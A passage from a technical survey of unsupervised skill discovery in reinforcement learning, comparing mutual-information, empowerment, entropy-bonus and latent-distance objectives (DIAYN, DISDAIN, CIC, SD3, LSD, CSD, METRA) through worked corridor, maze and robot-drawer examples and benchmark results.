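WAC = max_r min_z KL(p(s|z) ‖ pʳ(s)),

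where pʳ is the state distribution of the best policy for reward r. This cost depends on how the skills are spaced, which the maximum of I(S;Z) doesn't always settle. In one of their examples, a world with three states has five corners at the maximum distance from the average, and three skills are enough to reach the optimum. One choice of three is well spread out, while another includes two skills that visit nearly the same states. Both maximise I(S;Z).

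To break such ties, Yang and colleagues propose a measure called LSEPIN, for "least separability and informativeness":

LSEPIN = min_z I(S;1_z).

Here 1_z is 1 when skill z is running and 0 otherwise, so I(S;1_z) measures how much information the state gives about whether skill z is running. LSEPIN is this value for the skill that is hardest to distinguish from the others. With four equally likely skills, each in its own cell, LSEPIN is 0.81 bits. If skills 3 and 4 share a cell, I(S;Z) falls by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5 bits, but LSEPIN falls by more than half, to 0.31 bits. Because LSEPIN is a minimum over skills, it reveals nearly identical skills that an average such as I(S;Z) can hide.

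Yang and colleagues compare tied sets that share a skill z. They prove that the set with the higher I(S;1_z) has a lower adaptation cost for tasks where z is the skill furthest from the ideal policy. They also argue that raising LSEPIN can lower the worst-case adaptation cost when there are many states and the ideal policy is far from the average.

They call LSEPIN a measure of disentanglement, which can be confusing because Hu and colleagues use that word for skills whose components each affect one state variable. LSEPIN measures how distinguishable whole skills are from one another. In the corridor, it is 0.81 bits for all three sets, A, B and C. A high LSEPIN therefore means that a controller has distinct skills to start from, but not necessarily one that operates a lamp on its own.

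LSEPIN also leaves out corners that lie closer to the average than the selected skills do. Yang and colleagues therefore replace the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Maximising the sum of these distances over all pairs of skills can find corners that mutual information misses, but it can also select the same corner twice.

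Yang and colleagues' last algorithm, PWSEP, learns one skill at a time and places each as far as possible from every mixture of the earlier ones. In theory it finds every corner exactly once, so it would eventually learn to turn on lamp 1 and leave the rest alone. But it needs one skill per corner, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. The designer also has to set the distance between a lit lamp and an unlit one relative to the distance between two cells, which Yang and colleagues concede may require strong prior knowledge. Most of their results are theorems, illustrated by small experiments.

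### Control as the number of options

Mutual information does have a real advantage over simpler measures of variety. It ignores noise that the agent cannot influence, such as the randomly moving objects in Gregor and colleagues' experiments. If the corridor also contains a television R that shows random pictures, the chain rule gives

I(X,L,R;Z) = I(X,L;Z) + I(R;Z|X,L),

and the last term is 0, because the pictures don't depend on the skill. A reward for the variety of states alone, H(S), would go up with every new picture. The measure also picks out genuine influence. The algorithm draws z at random, without looking at the state, so if later states depend on z, the agent's behaviour must have caused it.

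Empowerment, which Variational Intrinsic Control set out to estimate, has the same foundation. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, write it in terms of the agent's next n actions A and what it senses afterwards, S′:

𝔈 = max I(A;S′), with the maximum over all ways of choosing the actions.

Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures what the agent could do rather than what it does. When actions have deterministic results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. An agent on an open grid that can step in four directions or stay put has 25 sequences of two actions. These lead to 13 different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. In a corner it can reach only six squares, which gives 2.58 bits. Salge and colleagues compare this to owning a corkscrew, which most people would prefer to have even with no bottle to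 open.

*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) also interprets the measure as the number of options the agent will have. Eysenbach and colleagues chose mutual information for DIAYN to express a similar idea, that the skill should control which states the agent visits. If control is measured by the number of options, DIAYN's objective is the right one, and sets A, B and C give equal control because each offers four options.

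A designer can specify which variables count. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects the components of the state that the agent seeks to control, and the calculation ignores the rest. The formula doesn't determine which sensor to use, and even the right sensor doesn't prevent side effects. If the sensor reads only the lamps, set A drops to 0 bits, but sets B and C both score 2 bits, even though set C moves the robot to another cell whenever it changes a lamp.

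Someone can also have many options that don't help them reach their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three moves, and a robot decides what those moves can affect. If the robot activates a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal, the person can flip one switch or none at each move. This gives the person 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment, but every goal is out of reach. If the robot instead freezes the switches and lets the person move towards the goals, every goal is attainable but empowerment is only 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would activate the switches.

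Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that if a person can reliably attain any of N separate goals, the states that follow must carry close to log₂ N bits about which goal the person was pursuing. The reverse doesn't hold. In an example with two goals, they swap the results, so that pursuing either goal brings about the other. The states still carry 0.9 bits about the goal, but the success rate falls from 90% to zero. They note that such a swap is harmless in skill discovery. A skill's number means nothing in advance, and a controller can learn by trial what each number does. Trial and error can't fix the switchboard, because a controller can't learn to reach a goal if all its options affect only variables unrelated to that goal.

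### Three thousand skills in an empty room

Even if control only means having many options, the older methods achieve much less of it than is possible. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, attribute this to how these methods estimate mutual information. The discriminator has been trained only on the current skills, so its predictions can be far off when the policy update uses it to evaluate very different ones. The lower bound then falls well below the true mutual information, and the agent may reject a change that would have made its skills more distinct.

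Their remedy is to give the discriminator the skill policy's parameters as an extra input, so that it can evaluate each candidate set of skills separately. One network chooses a whole set in a single action by mapping the starting observation to all the skill policy's parameters, and its reward is the estimated mutual information of the resulting skills. Since a policy can have thousands of parameters, they train a separate discriminator for each parameter, using data in which only that parameter varies.

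They tested this in small simulated worlds, with skills that last seven actions. The table gives the estimated mutual information in nats.

| World | Levy and colleagues | Same method with an ordinary discriminator | VIC | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square room, agent sees its coordinates | 8.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −0.4 |
| Same room, with two random numbers added to the observation | 7.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | −0.4 |
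| Pushing an object, agent sees an image | 6.4 | 2.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

In the square room, 8.0 nats correspond to about 2,980 distinct skills and 4.1 nats to about 60. The random numbers hardly lower the new method's score, as expected from the television example.

True mutual information can't be negative, so DIAYN's negative scores show that the estimates can be far too low. Part of the gap between the methods may therefore come from measurement error. The version with an ordinary discriminator is a fairer comparison because it differs from the full method in only one respect, and it still scores only about half as many nats in every row. However, the full method needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, and it takes so much computation that Levy and colleagues used only simple environments.

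Distinguishable skills give the agent control in Gregor and colleagues' sense, meaning that it can reliably reach a large number of states. In an empty room, this is close to control of each variable. Three thousand skills are enough for a grid of about 55 by 55 positions, so there is probably a skill that changes one coordinate and leaves the other nearly unchanged. But the same number of skills could cover every combination of at most 11 two-valued variables (2,048 states), because 12 would require 4,096. In the pushing task, 6.4 nats correspond to about 600 distinguishable results, but the score doesn't measure whether the agent can push the object to a chosen place and then return to where it was.

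## Why the discriminator reward discourages exploration

Levy and colleagues noted that a discriminator trained on the current skills can be inaccurate on very different ones. It has no training examples from states that no skill has visited, so it can do little better there than give each of the K skills a probability near 1/K. The reward for visiting such a state, log q(z|s) + log K, is therefore close to 0, while a familiar state that identifies the skill earns close to log K. As a result, the agent gets more reward for staying where the discriminator can already identify its skill than for going somewhere new.

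The discriminator reward discourages exploration even when exploring would improve the skills. Suppose that two of four skills share a square in a grid. The discriminator gives each of them a probability of one half there, so each earns 0.69 nats per visit. If one of them moves to an unvisited square, its reward first drops to 0. It rises to 1.39 only after the discriminator has trained on enough visits to identify the skill there, and by then policy updates may have moved the skill back. The incentive to leave is even weaker for a skill that already has a square to itself, because its reward would drop from 1.39 nats per visit and could at best return to that level later.

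Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, call this problem pessimistic exploration. They distinguish two reasons why a discriminator may be unsure. Two skills may visit the same state, in which case the policy has to change, or the discriminator may have too few examples, in which case the agent only has to visit the state more often. The reward is equally low in both cases, although in the second the agent should return to the state.

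### Ten skills in a maze

*Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott et al., 2020) proved that the problem also affects methods like DADS, where the reward is the log of the ratio between a state's probability under the current skill and its average probability over all skills. In a known state that only one of K skills reaches, the ratio is K and the reward is log K. In a state that no skill has reached, the model has no data to distinguish the skills, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is again 0.

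Campos and colleagues then trained ten skills with each kind of reward in two-dimensional mazes. The skills were easy to tell apart, but they stayed near the starting point and left most of the maze unvisited. The paper shows this in drawings of the routes, without percentages. More recently, DIAYN and DADS also had trouble getting past the first corner in the mazes used in *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (2025).

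The proof assumes an idealised discriminator. A neural network also makes predictions for places it has never seen, and Campos and colleagues found that theirs extrapolated into unvisited parts of the maze. If skill 1 has always gone left, the network may well assign it an even higher probability further to the left. In open space, this can encourage a skill to move further out, which may partly explain why DIAYN's half-cheetah learned to run. It helps less in a maze, where the route to a distant place often starts in the wrong direction.

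Their remedy, also called Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL), separates exploration from skill learning. In the first stage, an exploration algorithm collects states from as much of the environment as possible, without any skills. In the second, a network sorts these states into as many groups as there will be skills and learns a typical state for each group. Only in the third does a policy learn to reach the groups, with the reward

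r = log q(s|z),

which is highest at the typical state of group z and falls with distance from it. Since the model q no longer changes, a skill can earn this reward in a part of the maze that no earlier skill has visited. The ten skills spread across the whole maze.

EDL still depends on its first stage, exploration. In a maze with a narrow passage, the exploration algorithm failed to get through, so Campos and colleagues had to supply evenly spread states themselves. Their result shows that the mutual-information objective is compatible with wide coverage once someone has found the states, but finding them remains a separate problem.

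Wide coverage also doesn't bring control of each variable. Suppose the cells in the corridor with four cells and two lamps are two metres apart, and each lamp is recorded as 0 or 1. If exploration finds all 16 states equally often, the best way to divide them into four groups by distance is by cell. Each group's typical state then has both lamps at ½, equally far from on and off, so the lamps make no difference to the reward. The designer could make the four groups match the four lamp patterns by supplying only states in which the robot is in cell 1, but that requires knowing in advance that the lamps matter.

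### A bonus for disagreement

Strouse and colleagues keep exploration and skill learning together, and pay the agent for visiting states where the discriminator lacks examples. To find such states, they train several discriminators from different random starting points. After enough visits to a state, all of them should make the same prediction there. In an unfamiliar state they will probably differ. The bonus, called DISDAIN, is

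r = H[(1/N) Σ qᵢ(Z|s)] − (1/N) Σ H[qᵢ(Z|s)],

where N is the number of discriminators and H the entropy of a prediction. The first term is the uncertainty of their average prediction and the second is their average uncertainty.

Suppose one of two discriminators assigns all its probability to skill 1 and the other assigns all of it to skill 2. Each prediction has an entropy of 0, but their average is half and half, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the bonus is 0.69. If both discriminators instead give skills 1 and 2 equal probability, the individual predictions and their average all have an entropy of 0.69, and the bonus is 0. A bonus of 0 is correct when two skills really share a state. But the bonus would also be 0 in an unvisited state where both discriminators happened to make the same uncertain prediction, so the method relies on their different initialisations to make them disagree.

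The first test was a grid of four rooms with 104 squares. The agent started in a corner and had 20 steps, enough to reach any of 103 squares. It had 128 skills to learn. Strouse and colleagues converted the average reward into an effective number of skills learned, 2 to the power of the reward in bits. Without a bonus, the agent learned fewer than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With the bonus, it explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, around 90 in the best runs. These figures come from the better half of each method's 20 runs.

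They also tested whether the skills could be used to reach a chosen square. For each square, they took the skill to which the discriminator gave the highest probability there and ran it once. Agents with more skills reached more of the squares. This tests control, but only of position, the one variable in the grid.

A simpler bonus, which shrinks the more often a skill has ended in a square, worked about as well in the four rooms. Counting visits is impractical in Atari games, which have far too many possible screens. For Atari, Strouse and colleagues compared DISDAIN with random network distillation (RND), a common novelty bonus. RND trains one network to match the outputs of a second, random one, and rewards the agent where the match is poor. The table compares each method with plain skill learning on 57 games, with 64 skills.

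| Added to plain skill learning | Games with more skills | Games with over five more skills |
|---|---|---|
| Several discriminators and the disagreement bonus | 52 | 18 |
| Several discriminators, no bonus | 35 | 9 |
| RND | 28 | 2 |

RND helped in about as many games as expected by chance, and it made results worse once its bonus was as large as the skill reward. Strouse and colleagues suggest that this is because RND was designed for rewards that stay the same, while the discriminator's reward keeps changing. The gains from disagreement were also modest in most games, with the agent gaining five skills or fewer in 39 of the 57.

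The bonus fades as the discriminators come to agree, leaving only the skill reward at the end of training. Strouse and colleagues consider this an advantage, but *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) points out the drawback that all skills share the same bonus. Once one skill has visited a new room often enough for the discriminators to agree, a second skill gets no bonus for going there, even if that skill is still crowded together with others near the start.

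### Two ways to write the same quantity

The mutual information between skills Z and states S can be written in a reverse form, H(Z) − H(Z|S), or a forward form, H(S) − H(S|Z). DIAYN uses the reverse form with H(Z) fixed, so the agent can only reduce H(Z|S), and no term directly measures the variety of states. Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) prefer the forward form in *CIC* because it includes that variety as a separate term, H(S).

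The two forms are equal, so the preference needs explaining. Laskin and colleagues give an example with four skills in a 10 by 10 grid, where the agent can maximise either form by sending each skill to a different neighbouring square. The table compares that solution with two others, assuming that each skill spends equal time on all the squares it uses.

| What the four skills do | H(S) | H(S\|Z) | I(S;Z) |
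|---|---|---|---|
| Each stays on its own square near the start | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Each roams its own quarter of the grid | 6.64 bits | 4.64 bits | 2 bits |
| All roam the whole grid | 6.64 bits | 6.64 bits | 0 bits |

Roaming a quarter of the grid adds 4.64 bits to both terms of the forward form, and these increases cancel out. The exact forward form therefore rewards exploration no more than the reverse form does.

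The forms differ when an algorithm estimates their terms separately. DADS estimates the variety of next states from its own skills' predictions, so it has no independent measure of novelty. As a result, Campos and colleagues showed, an unseen state receives a reward of 0. A particle estimator instead measures how far a state is from its nearest neighbours among the states visited so far. *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that practise without rewards, includes several methods that use such an estimator. These methods give a high reward to a state far from all earlier ones, whether or not it identifies the skill.

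Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC), the method of Laskin and colleagues, combines a particle estimator with a new type of discriminator. It looks at a transition, which is a pair of successive states, and turns both the transition and the skill variable into vectors. For a batch of transitions and skills, training makes each transition's vector similar to that of its own skill and dissimilar to those of the others. This is called contrastive learning, and it allows CIC to use a skill variable with 64 real-numbered components. The reward is then, up to a constant factor,

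r = (1/k) Σ log ‖h − hⱼ‖,

where h is the vector of the current transition and the hⱼ are its k nearest neighbours among stored transitions. Doubling all these distances adds 0.69 nats. There is no equivalent of log K, the point at which a discriminator reward stops growing. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, also interpret METRA's reward as mutual information plus an exploration bonus.

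### Static poses and better scores

Laskin and colleagues tested CIC on the URLB benchmark, which has 12 tasks for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. The agent trains for 2 million steps without a task reward, then for 100,000 steps on one task. A score of 1 means the agent does as well as one trained only on the task for 2 million steps. The table gives the average of the middle half of all runs, with ten runs per task.

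| Method | What the agent gets paid for in practice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CIC | Varied transitions, compared in a space shaped by the skills | 0.77 |
| APT | Varied states, no skills | 0.65 |
| ProtoRL | Varied states, no skills | 0.65 |
| APS | Varied states and recognisable skills | 0.43 |
| DIAYN | Recognisable skills | 0.40 |

APT is close to CIC with the skills removed, and it accounts for about two thirds of CIC's lead over DIAYN, so most of the improvement seems to come from exploration. But an entropy reward doesn't guarantee a good result. APS also uses the forward form and a particle estimator, yet it scores hardly better than DIAYN. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to its discriminator, which can only handle skill variables with about ten components.

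Pictures of DIAYN's skills after 2 million steps show the walker and the four-legged robot frozen in various poses, which earlier researchers had compared to yoga. The discriminator reward produced these poses because a robot that holds one pose is recognisable at every step, whereas a moving robot passes through states that other skills may also visit. The poses were of some use for standing still, where the four-legged robot scored 851 points after training with DIAYN and 761 with CIC. On the four arm-reaching tasks, however, DIAYN scored between 19 and 39 points, compared with 138 to 163 for CIC.

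This seems to conflict with the running and hopping that Eysenbach and colleagues saw in 2018. Laskin and colleagues attribute the difference to when episodes end. They tested DIAYN on the earlier hopper, where a fall ended the episode and stopped the rewards, and on a version where every episode lasts 1,000 steps. DIAYN did well on the earlier version but scored almost nothing on the fixed-length one. On the earlier version, an agent that received 1 point per step did even better than DIAYN. Some of DIAYN's early success therefore came from ending episodes at a fall, a rule unrelated to telling skills apart.

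*Unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control* (Laskin, 2022) concludes that the fault lies in the approximation of mutual information, not in maximising it. The example of the four squares suggests otherwise, because visiting only four of the 100 states maximises the exact objective. The conclusion is more plausible if the number of skills is very large. With a skill for each of the 100 squares, the agent would have to visit all of them to reach the maximum.

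### What the entropy reward leaves out

CIC's reward for a transition is the same whichever skill is running. Laskin and colleagues tried adding a term that does depend on the skill, on eight walking tasks with three runs each. The average score was 0.78 with the entropy reward alone, 0.77 with the discriminator's uncertainty added, and 0.62 with the discriminator's output added. They therefore left the discriminator out of the reward and used it only to shape the vectors. Shaping the vectors still matters, since the agent's performance on a standing task collapsed without contrastive training. They think this training places similar behaviours close together, so that the agent has to do something really different to earn a reward.

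But nothing in the reward now requires a skill to have a consistent result. In the grid example, H(S) is 6.64 bits both when each skill keeps to its own quarter and when all four roam everywhere, so a reward for H(S) alone is the same whether the mutual information is 2 bits or zero. Laskin and colleagues acknowledge that most of CIC's skills are rather chaotic, although some values of z produce walking or balancing. *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) even classes CIC with the methods that only collect varied data, which is consistent with CIC's poor results when a high-level controller had to choose among its skills.

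The benchmark hardly penalises this. CIC gets 4,000 steps to find a good skill, and it tries only vectors whose 64 components all have the same value, such as 0.1 or 0.2. It then trains the whole policy on the task for the remaining 96,000 steps. A high score means that pretraining gave the agent a good starting point, which doesn't require a skill that reliably produces any particular result.

An entropy reward can even worsen control of separate variables. In set A in the corridor, each skill goes to its own cell and leaves the lamps off, which gives H(S) = 2 bits. If the robot also sets both lamps at random on arrival, H(S) rises to 4 bits, but the mutual information stays at 2 bits because the cell still identifies the skill. An objective based on I(S;Z) therefore gives both behaviours the same score, while a reward for H(S) is higher when the robot sets the lamps at random.

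Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues call the conflict a trade-off between coverage and directedness (reliably reaching distinct regions). In their method, UPSIDE, each skill first heads for a region and then spreads out around it. *AMPED* (2025) uses separate rewards for the two aims and tries to balance them during training. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) uses a contrastive reward for distinct skills, but adds CIC's entropy reward because the contrastive reward does not ensure exploration.

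### Coverage and usefulness measured separately

*An Empirical Investigation of Mutual Information Skill Learning* (Mohamed, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2022) found that training choices that increase coverage can make it harder for the agent to learn tasks. It compared on-policy versions of mutual-information methods, which use only the agent's latest experience, with off-policy versions, which also reuse older experience. The on-policy versions covered more states, but the off-policy versions needed less experience to learn a task afterwards. Regularising the discriminator, which limits how closely it fits its training data, also improved results on tasks. The comparison varied the learning algorithm rather than the entropy reward, so it supports the trade-off only indirectly.

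More direct evidence comes from Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*. Their method, SD3, estimates how often each skill visits a state, which they write as d_z(s), and rewards a skill for visiting states that the others do not:

r = log [λ d_z(s) / (λ d_z(s) p(z) + Σ d_z′(s) p(z′))],

where the sum runs over the other skills. If λ is 1, the average of this reward is exactly I(S;Z). A larger λ makes overlap less costly. With four equally likely skills, a state that all of them visit equally often earns 0 when λ is 1 and 0.47 nats when λ is 2, while a state that only one visits earns 1.39 in both cases. Xiao and colleagues prove that the average exceeds I(S;Z) by at most log λ.

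They add a second reward for exploration. In a small environment, it is approximately

r = (|S|/2) / (N(s,z) + κ),

where N(s,z) is the number of times that skill z has visited state s and κ is a small constant. Because each skill has its own count, a skill that arrives late in a room still gets the full bonus there, which avoids the drawback of a shared bonus.

Xiao and colleagues trained ten skills for 250,000 steps in a maze. DIAYN and DADS produced clearly separate routes that did not reach the far corner. CIC covered the most ground, but its skills' routes were mixed together. SD3 reached the far corner with routes that were still easy to tell apart. Xiao and colleagues also varied the weight of SD3's exploration reward, with everything else unchanged. At 0 and 0.02, the skills were distinct but left part of the maze unexplored. At 0.08, they explored enough, but repeated runs of a skill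 ended in scattered places. A weight of 0.04 was a reasonable compromise. This is the clearest demonstration of the trade-off, although it comes from drawings of a single maze, in which position is the only variable.

On the 12 URLB tasks, SD3 scored 77.4% and CIC 75.2%, so SD3's more distinct skills helped little there. The difference was larger when Xiao and colleagues added random noise during practice. SD3 kept 86% of its normal score and CIC kept 72%, probably because noise makes states look more varied, which distorts an entropy reward.

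SD3's main results come from skills picked at random and then trained further on each task. When Xiao and colleagues trained a high-level controller to choose among the skills for the four-legged robot, performance fell. They attribute this to the limit of 100,000 steps, which they consider too few for a controller to learn. They may be right, but the results still don't show that a controller can use SD3's distinct skills. Like mutual information, SD3's skill reward also cannot distinguish sets A and C in the corridor, which earn the same reward whatever the value of λ.

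## Rewarding movement along a latent direction

SD3's skill reward, like mutual information, does not depend on how far apart the states are. Latent alignment objectives, such as those of LSD, CSD and METRA, take distance into account. A state encoder φ maps each state to a point in a latent space, and the skill variable z is a direction in that space. The further a skill moves the encoded state along z, the larger the reward.

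### A dependency measure with distance in it

Mutual information is the KL divergence between two distributions over pairs of a state and a skill:

I(S;Z) = KL(p(s,z) ‖ p(s)p(z)).

In p(s,z), each state comes with the skill that produced it. In p(s)p(z), states and skills form random pairs. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, replaced the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance W:

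I_W(S;Z) = W(p(s,z), p(s)p(z)).

Suppose two skills are equally likely, and one ends 10 m to the right of the start while the other ends 10 m to the left. If final states are paired with skills at random, half of the states are on the wrong side for their skill. The probability on these states must move 20 m to the correct side, so the Wasserstein dependency measure I_W is ½ × 20 = 10 m, if probability may move between states but not between skills. If the skills end only 1 cm from the start, I_W drops to 0.01 m, but the mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

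Ozair and colleagues developed the measure for learning to encode images. An encoder trained to maximise mutual information can exaggerate one small difference between images and ignore the rest, because one difference is enough to tell them apart. They also point out that someone has to choose the distance in advance, and that this choice reflects prior beliefs about the task. LSD, CSD and METRA differ mainly in which distance they use.

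### From the measure to a reward for each step

Finding the cheapest way to move all the probability is impractical. A theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives an equivalent formula:

I_W(S;Z) = max E_{p(s,z)}[f(s,z)] − E_{p(s)p(z)}[f(s,z)].

The function f, called the critic, scores each pair, and the score should be high for real pairs and low for random ones. The maximum is over all critics whose score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance (1-Lipschitz functions). Without this limit, doubling every score would double the result. In the example above, with z = 1 for right and z = −1 for left, the critic f(s,z) = s·z gives every real pair a score of 10. Random pairs average 0, so the difference is again 10.

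The critic could already serve as a reward, but the agent would have to compare every state with many randomly drawn skills. To avoid these comparisons, Park and colleagues first write the critic in METRA as an inner product, f(s,z) = φ(s)·ψ(z), where φ and ψ turn the state and the skill variable into vectors. They prove that such products can approximate any continuous critic if the vectors have enough dimensions. They then score only the last state of the episode, s_T, and set ψ(z) = z. If z has a mean of zero, the average over random pairs is zero, which leaves E[φ(s_T)·z].

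This would still be a single reward at the end of the episode. But the final encoded state is the encoded starting state plus all the changes along the way:

φ(s_T) = φ(s₀) + Σ [φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)].

The starting state doesn't depend on z, so its contribution averages to zero. Each remaining term becomes the reward for one step:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

For example, if a step moves the encoded state by (0.6, 0.8), the reward is 1 for z = (0.6, 0.8), 0 for z = (0.8, −0.6) and −1 for z = (−0.6, −0.8).

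The limit on the critic becomes a limit on how fast φ may change:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x,y) for all states x and y,

where d is the chosen distance. Without it, φ could inflate the reward by stretching the latent space while the robot stood nearly still. With it, a skill whose z has length 1 can't earn more in an episode than the distance between its first and last states.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, had already introduced this reward in LSD, without the Wasserstein measure. They started from a discriminator that tries to predict z from the change Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀), and expanded its squared error:

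−½‖z − Δ‖² = Δ·z − ½‖Δ‖² − ½‖z‖².

The term Δ·z rewards movement in the direction of z, while −½‖Δ‖² penalises long movements. LSD keeps the reward and replaces the penalty with the limit on φ.

They also showed why z needs a mean of zero. Suppose four skills have the codes (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0) and so on. The agent could go to the same distant state under every skill, and the first component of φ could equal the distance. The average reward would then be a quarter of the distance, although all four skills are identical. LSD instead uses (1, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓) and its rearrangements, so the average reward for identical skills is zero.

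### One round of METRA

METRA uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps from one state to another. The encoder φ needs to satisfy the limit only for neighbouring states, because if φ changes by at most 1 in each step, it changes by at most k over k steps. This avoids computing the distance for every pair of states, which would be infeasible.

In each round, the agent runs eight episodes, each with its own randomly drawn z, and stores the steps. Training on stored steps then changes the encoder to increase

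(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z + λ min(ε, 1 − ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖²).

The first part is the agent's own reward, and the second penalises φ for changing by more than 1 in a step. The weight λ rises when the changes are too large and falls when they are within the limit. The constant ε, set to 0.001, limits how much φ can gain from making its changes very small. Because the penalty is averaged over sampled steps, it enforces the limit only approximately. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then updates the policy to increase r.

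As in DIAYN, training each network helps the other. The encoder stretches the latent space along directions in which the skills already differ, and the policy then moves further in those directions.

The encoder also provides a way to reach a goal g without training a controller. From state s, the agent simply chooses the direction towards the goal:

z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖.

The LSD paper tests this with a point moving in a plane, trained from starting positions within 10 units of the centre in each coordinate. LSD reached 92% of goals set up to 80 units from the centre in each coordinate, while DIAYN reached 5%. A direction still has meaning in places the agent has never visited, whereas DIAYN's discriminator has to extrapolate there. But position was the only variable, so the test couldn't reveal side effects on other variables.

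### Three ways to measure distance

| Method | Distance between two states | What earns the most |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | Straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their numbers | Large changes in those numbers |
| CSD | How unlikely the change is under a model of the current skills | Changes that the skills rarely produce |
| METRA | Smallest number of steps | States that take a long time to reach |

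LSD's skills moved the simulated ant far from its starting point in almost every direction. Of the six earlier methods compared, only IBOL learned to travel without prior information that position mattered. DIAYN and DADS mostly learned poses, and by the end of training their skills changed the state of the ant and the half-cheetah less than random actions did.

However, Euclidean distance treats every number in the state equally. In the Fetch environments, where a robot arm can push, slide or pick up an object, a centimetre of gripper movement counts as much as a centimetre of object movement, but the gripper is much easier to move. LSD's developers reported that it moved the object in many directions, but they had restricted the encoder's input to the object. When Park and colleagues gave LSD the full state in their CSD experiments, it moved only the arm.

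CSD's remedy is to train a model that predicts the next state from the current one under the agent's present skills. The model gives each state variable an expected value μᵢ and a typical deviation σᵢ, and the distance is

d(s,s′) = Σ ((s′ᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)².

If the gripper typically moves 5 cm in a step and the object 0.5 cm, a 5 cm movement counts as 1 for the gripper and 100 for the object. As the agent gets better at moving the object, σ for the object grows and further movement becomes less valuable. In the kitchen, the distance assigned to moving the sliding cabinet was large after about 4,000 episodes. It shrank once the robot had learned to move the cabinet, and the robot then learned to lift the kettle and open the microwave.

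This formula is not a proper distance. For example, its value from one state to another can differ from its value in the reverse direction. Park and colleagues prove that the limit on φ automatically turns it into a proper distance by using the path with the smallest total value between two states. A rare change is therefore valuable only if the agent can't reach the same result through a series of common ones.

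CSD was the only one of four methods to move the object in all three Fetch environments. Rescaling LSD's state by the typical size of each variable's changes did not produce the same result. On the picking task, even when both encoders received only the object's position, CSD learned to pick up the object in all eight runs and LSD in only three. LSD mostly threw the object, which also moves it a long way.

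### Walking from camera images

Neither Euclidean distance nor CSD's model works well with camera images, because a small movement can change thousands of pixels and a shift in lighting can change even more without the robot moving. Temporal distance depends on how long it takes to get from one state to another, so it is the same whether the agent receives joint angles or an image.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five environments, with eight runs in the main comparisons. The ant's state was given as 29 numbers and the half-cheetah's as 18. A four-legged robot, a humanoid and a kitchen robot arm received only 64-by-64-pixel colour images. The floor beneath the four-legged robot and the humanoid varied in colour from place to place, so the images revealed their position.

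METRA was the only method that learned to move the four-legged robot and the humanoid in various directions, which no unsupervised method had done from images before. LSD succeeded for the robots with numerical states but failed with images. Methods that only seek novelty did reasonably well in the kitchen but struggled even with the ant, because its joints can always form new combinations of angles.

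A high-level controller also did best, or nearly best, with METRA's skills in all five tasks that Park and colleagues tried. Most of these tasks involved reaching positions, and one involved jumping over hurdles. In a separate comparison, METRA was better than LEXA at reaching goals without further training in all five environments, even though LEXA trains a policy specifically to reach goals. This is strong evidence that temporal distance solves much of the exploration problem. Yet for the four walking and running robots, coverage counted only the places the robot visited, so the results give little evidence about whether it could change one variable without changing the others.

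### A robot and a drawer

Suppose a robot can move up to 50 units to either side of its starting position x = 0. A drawer starts half open at y = 0, and the robot can open or close it by up to 5 units. Each step moves either the robot or the drawer by one unit. The latent space has one dimension, and the two skills are z = 1 and z = −1.

If the encoder records only position, φ = x, one skill drives the robot to the far right and the other drives it to the far left, and each earns 50. If it records only the drawer, φ = y, the skills open and close the drawer and earn 5. The encoder can also record the sum, φ = x + y, which still changes by only 1 per step. The best skill for z = 1 then drives the robot to the right and opens the drawer, which takes 55 steps and earns 55. This is the maximum, because no state is more than 55 steps from the start.

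So if an episode lasts at least 55 steps, the reward is highest when the robot moves both variables together. A controller then has no skill for opening the drawer without also moving the robot. Stopping a skill early doesn't reliably help, because robot steps and drawer steps earn the same reward and training can produce them in any order. The encoder φ = x − y also earns a reward of 55, but with it the drawer closes as the robot goes right. The agent learns one of these two combinations by chance.

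Over 50 steps, a skill can earn a reward of at most 50, and it can reach that by moving only the robot. Moving the drawer too cannot increase the maximum. For example, a skill that moves the robot 45 units and the drawer 5 earns 50 under φ = x + y, the same as a skill that moves the robot 50 units under φ = x.

The same thing happens with other distances. The table shows the highest reward per skill if episodes are long enough.

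| How distance counts | Position alone | Drawer alone | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps, as in METRA | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Straight line, as in LSD | 50 | 5 | 50.2 |
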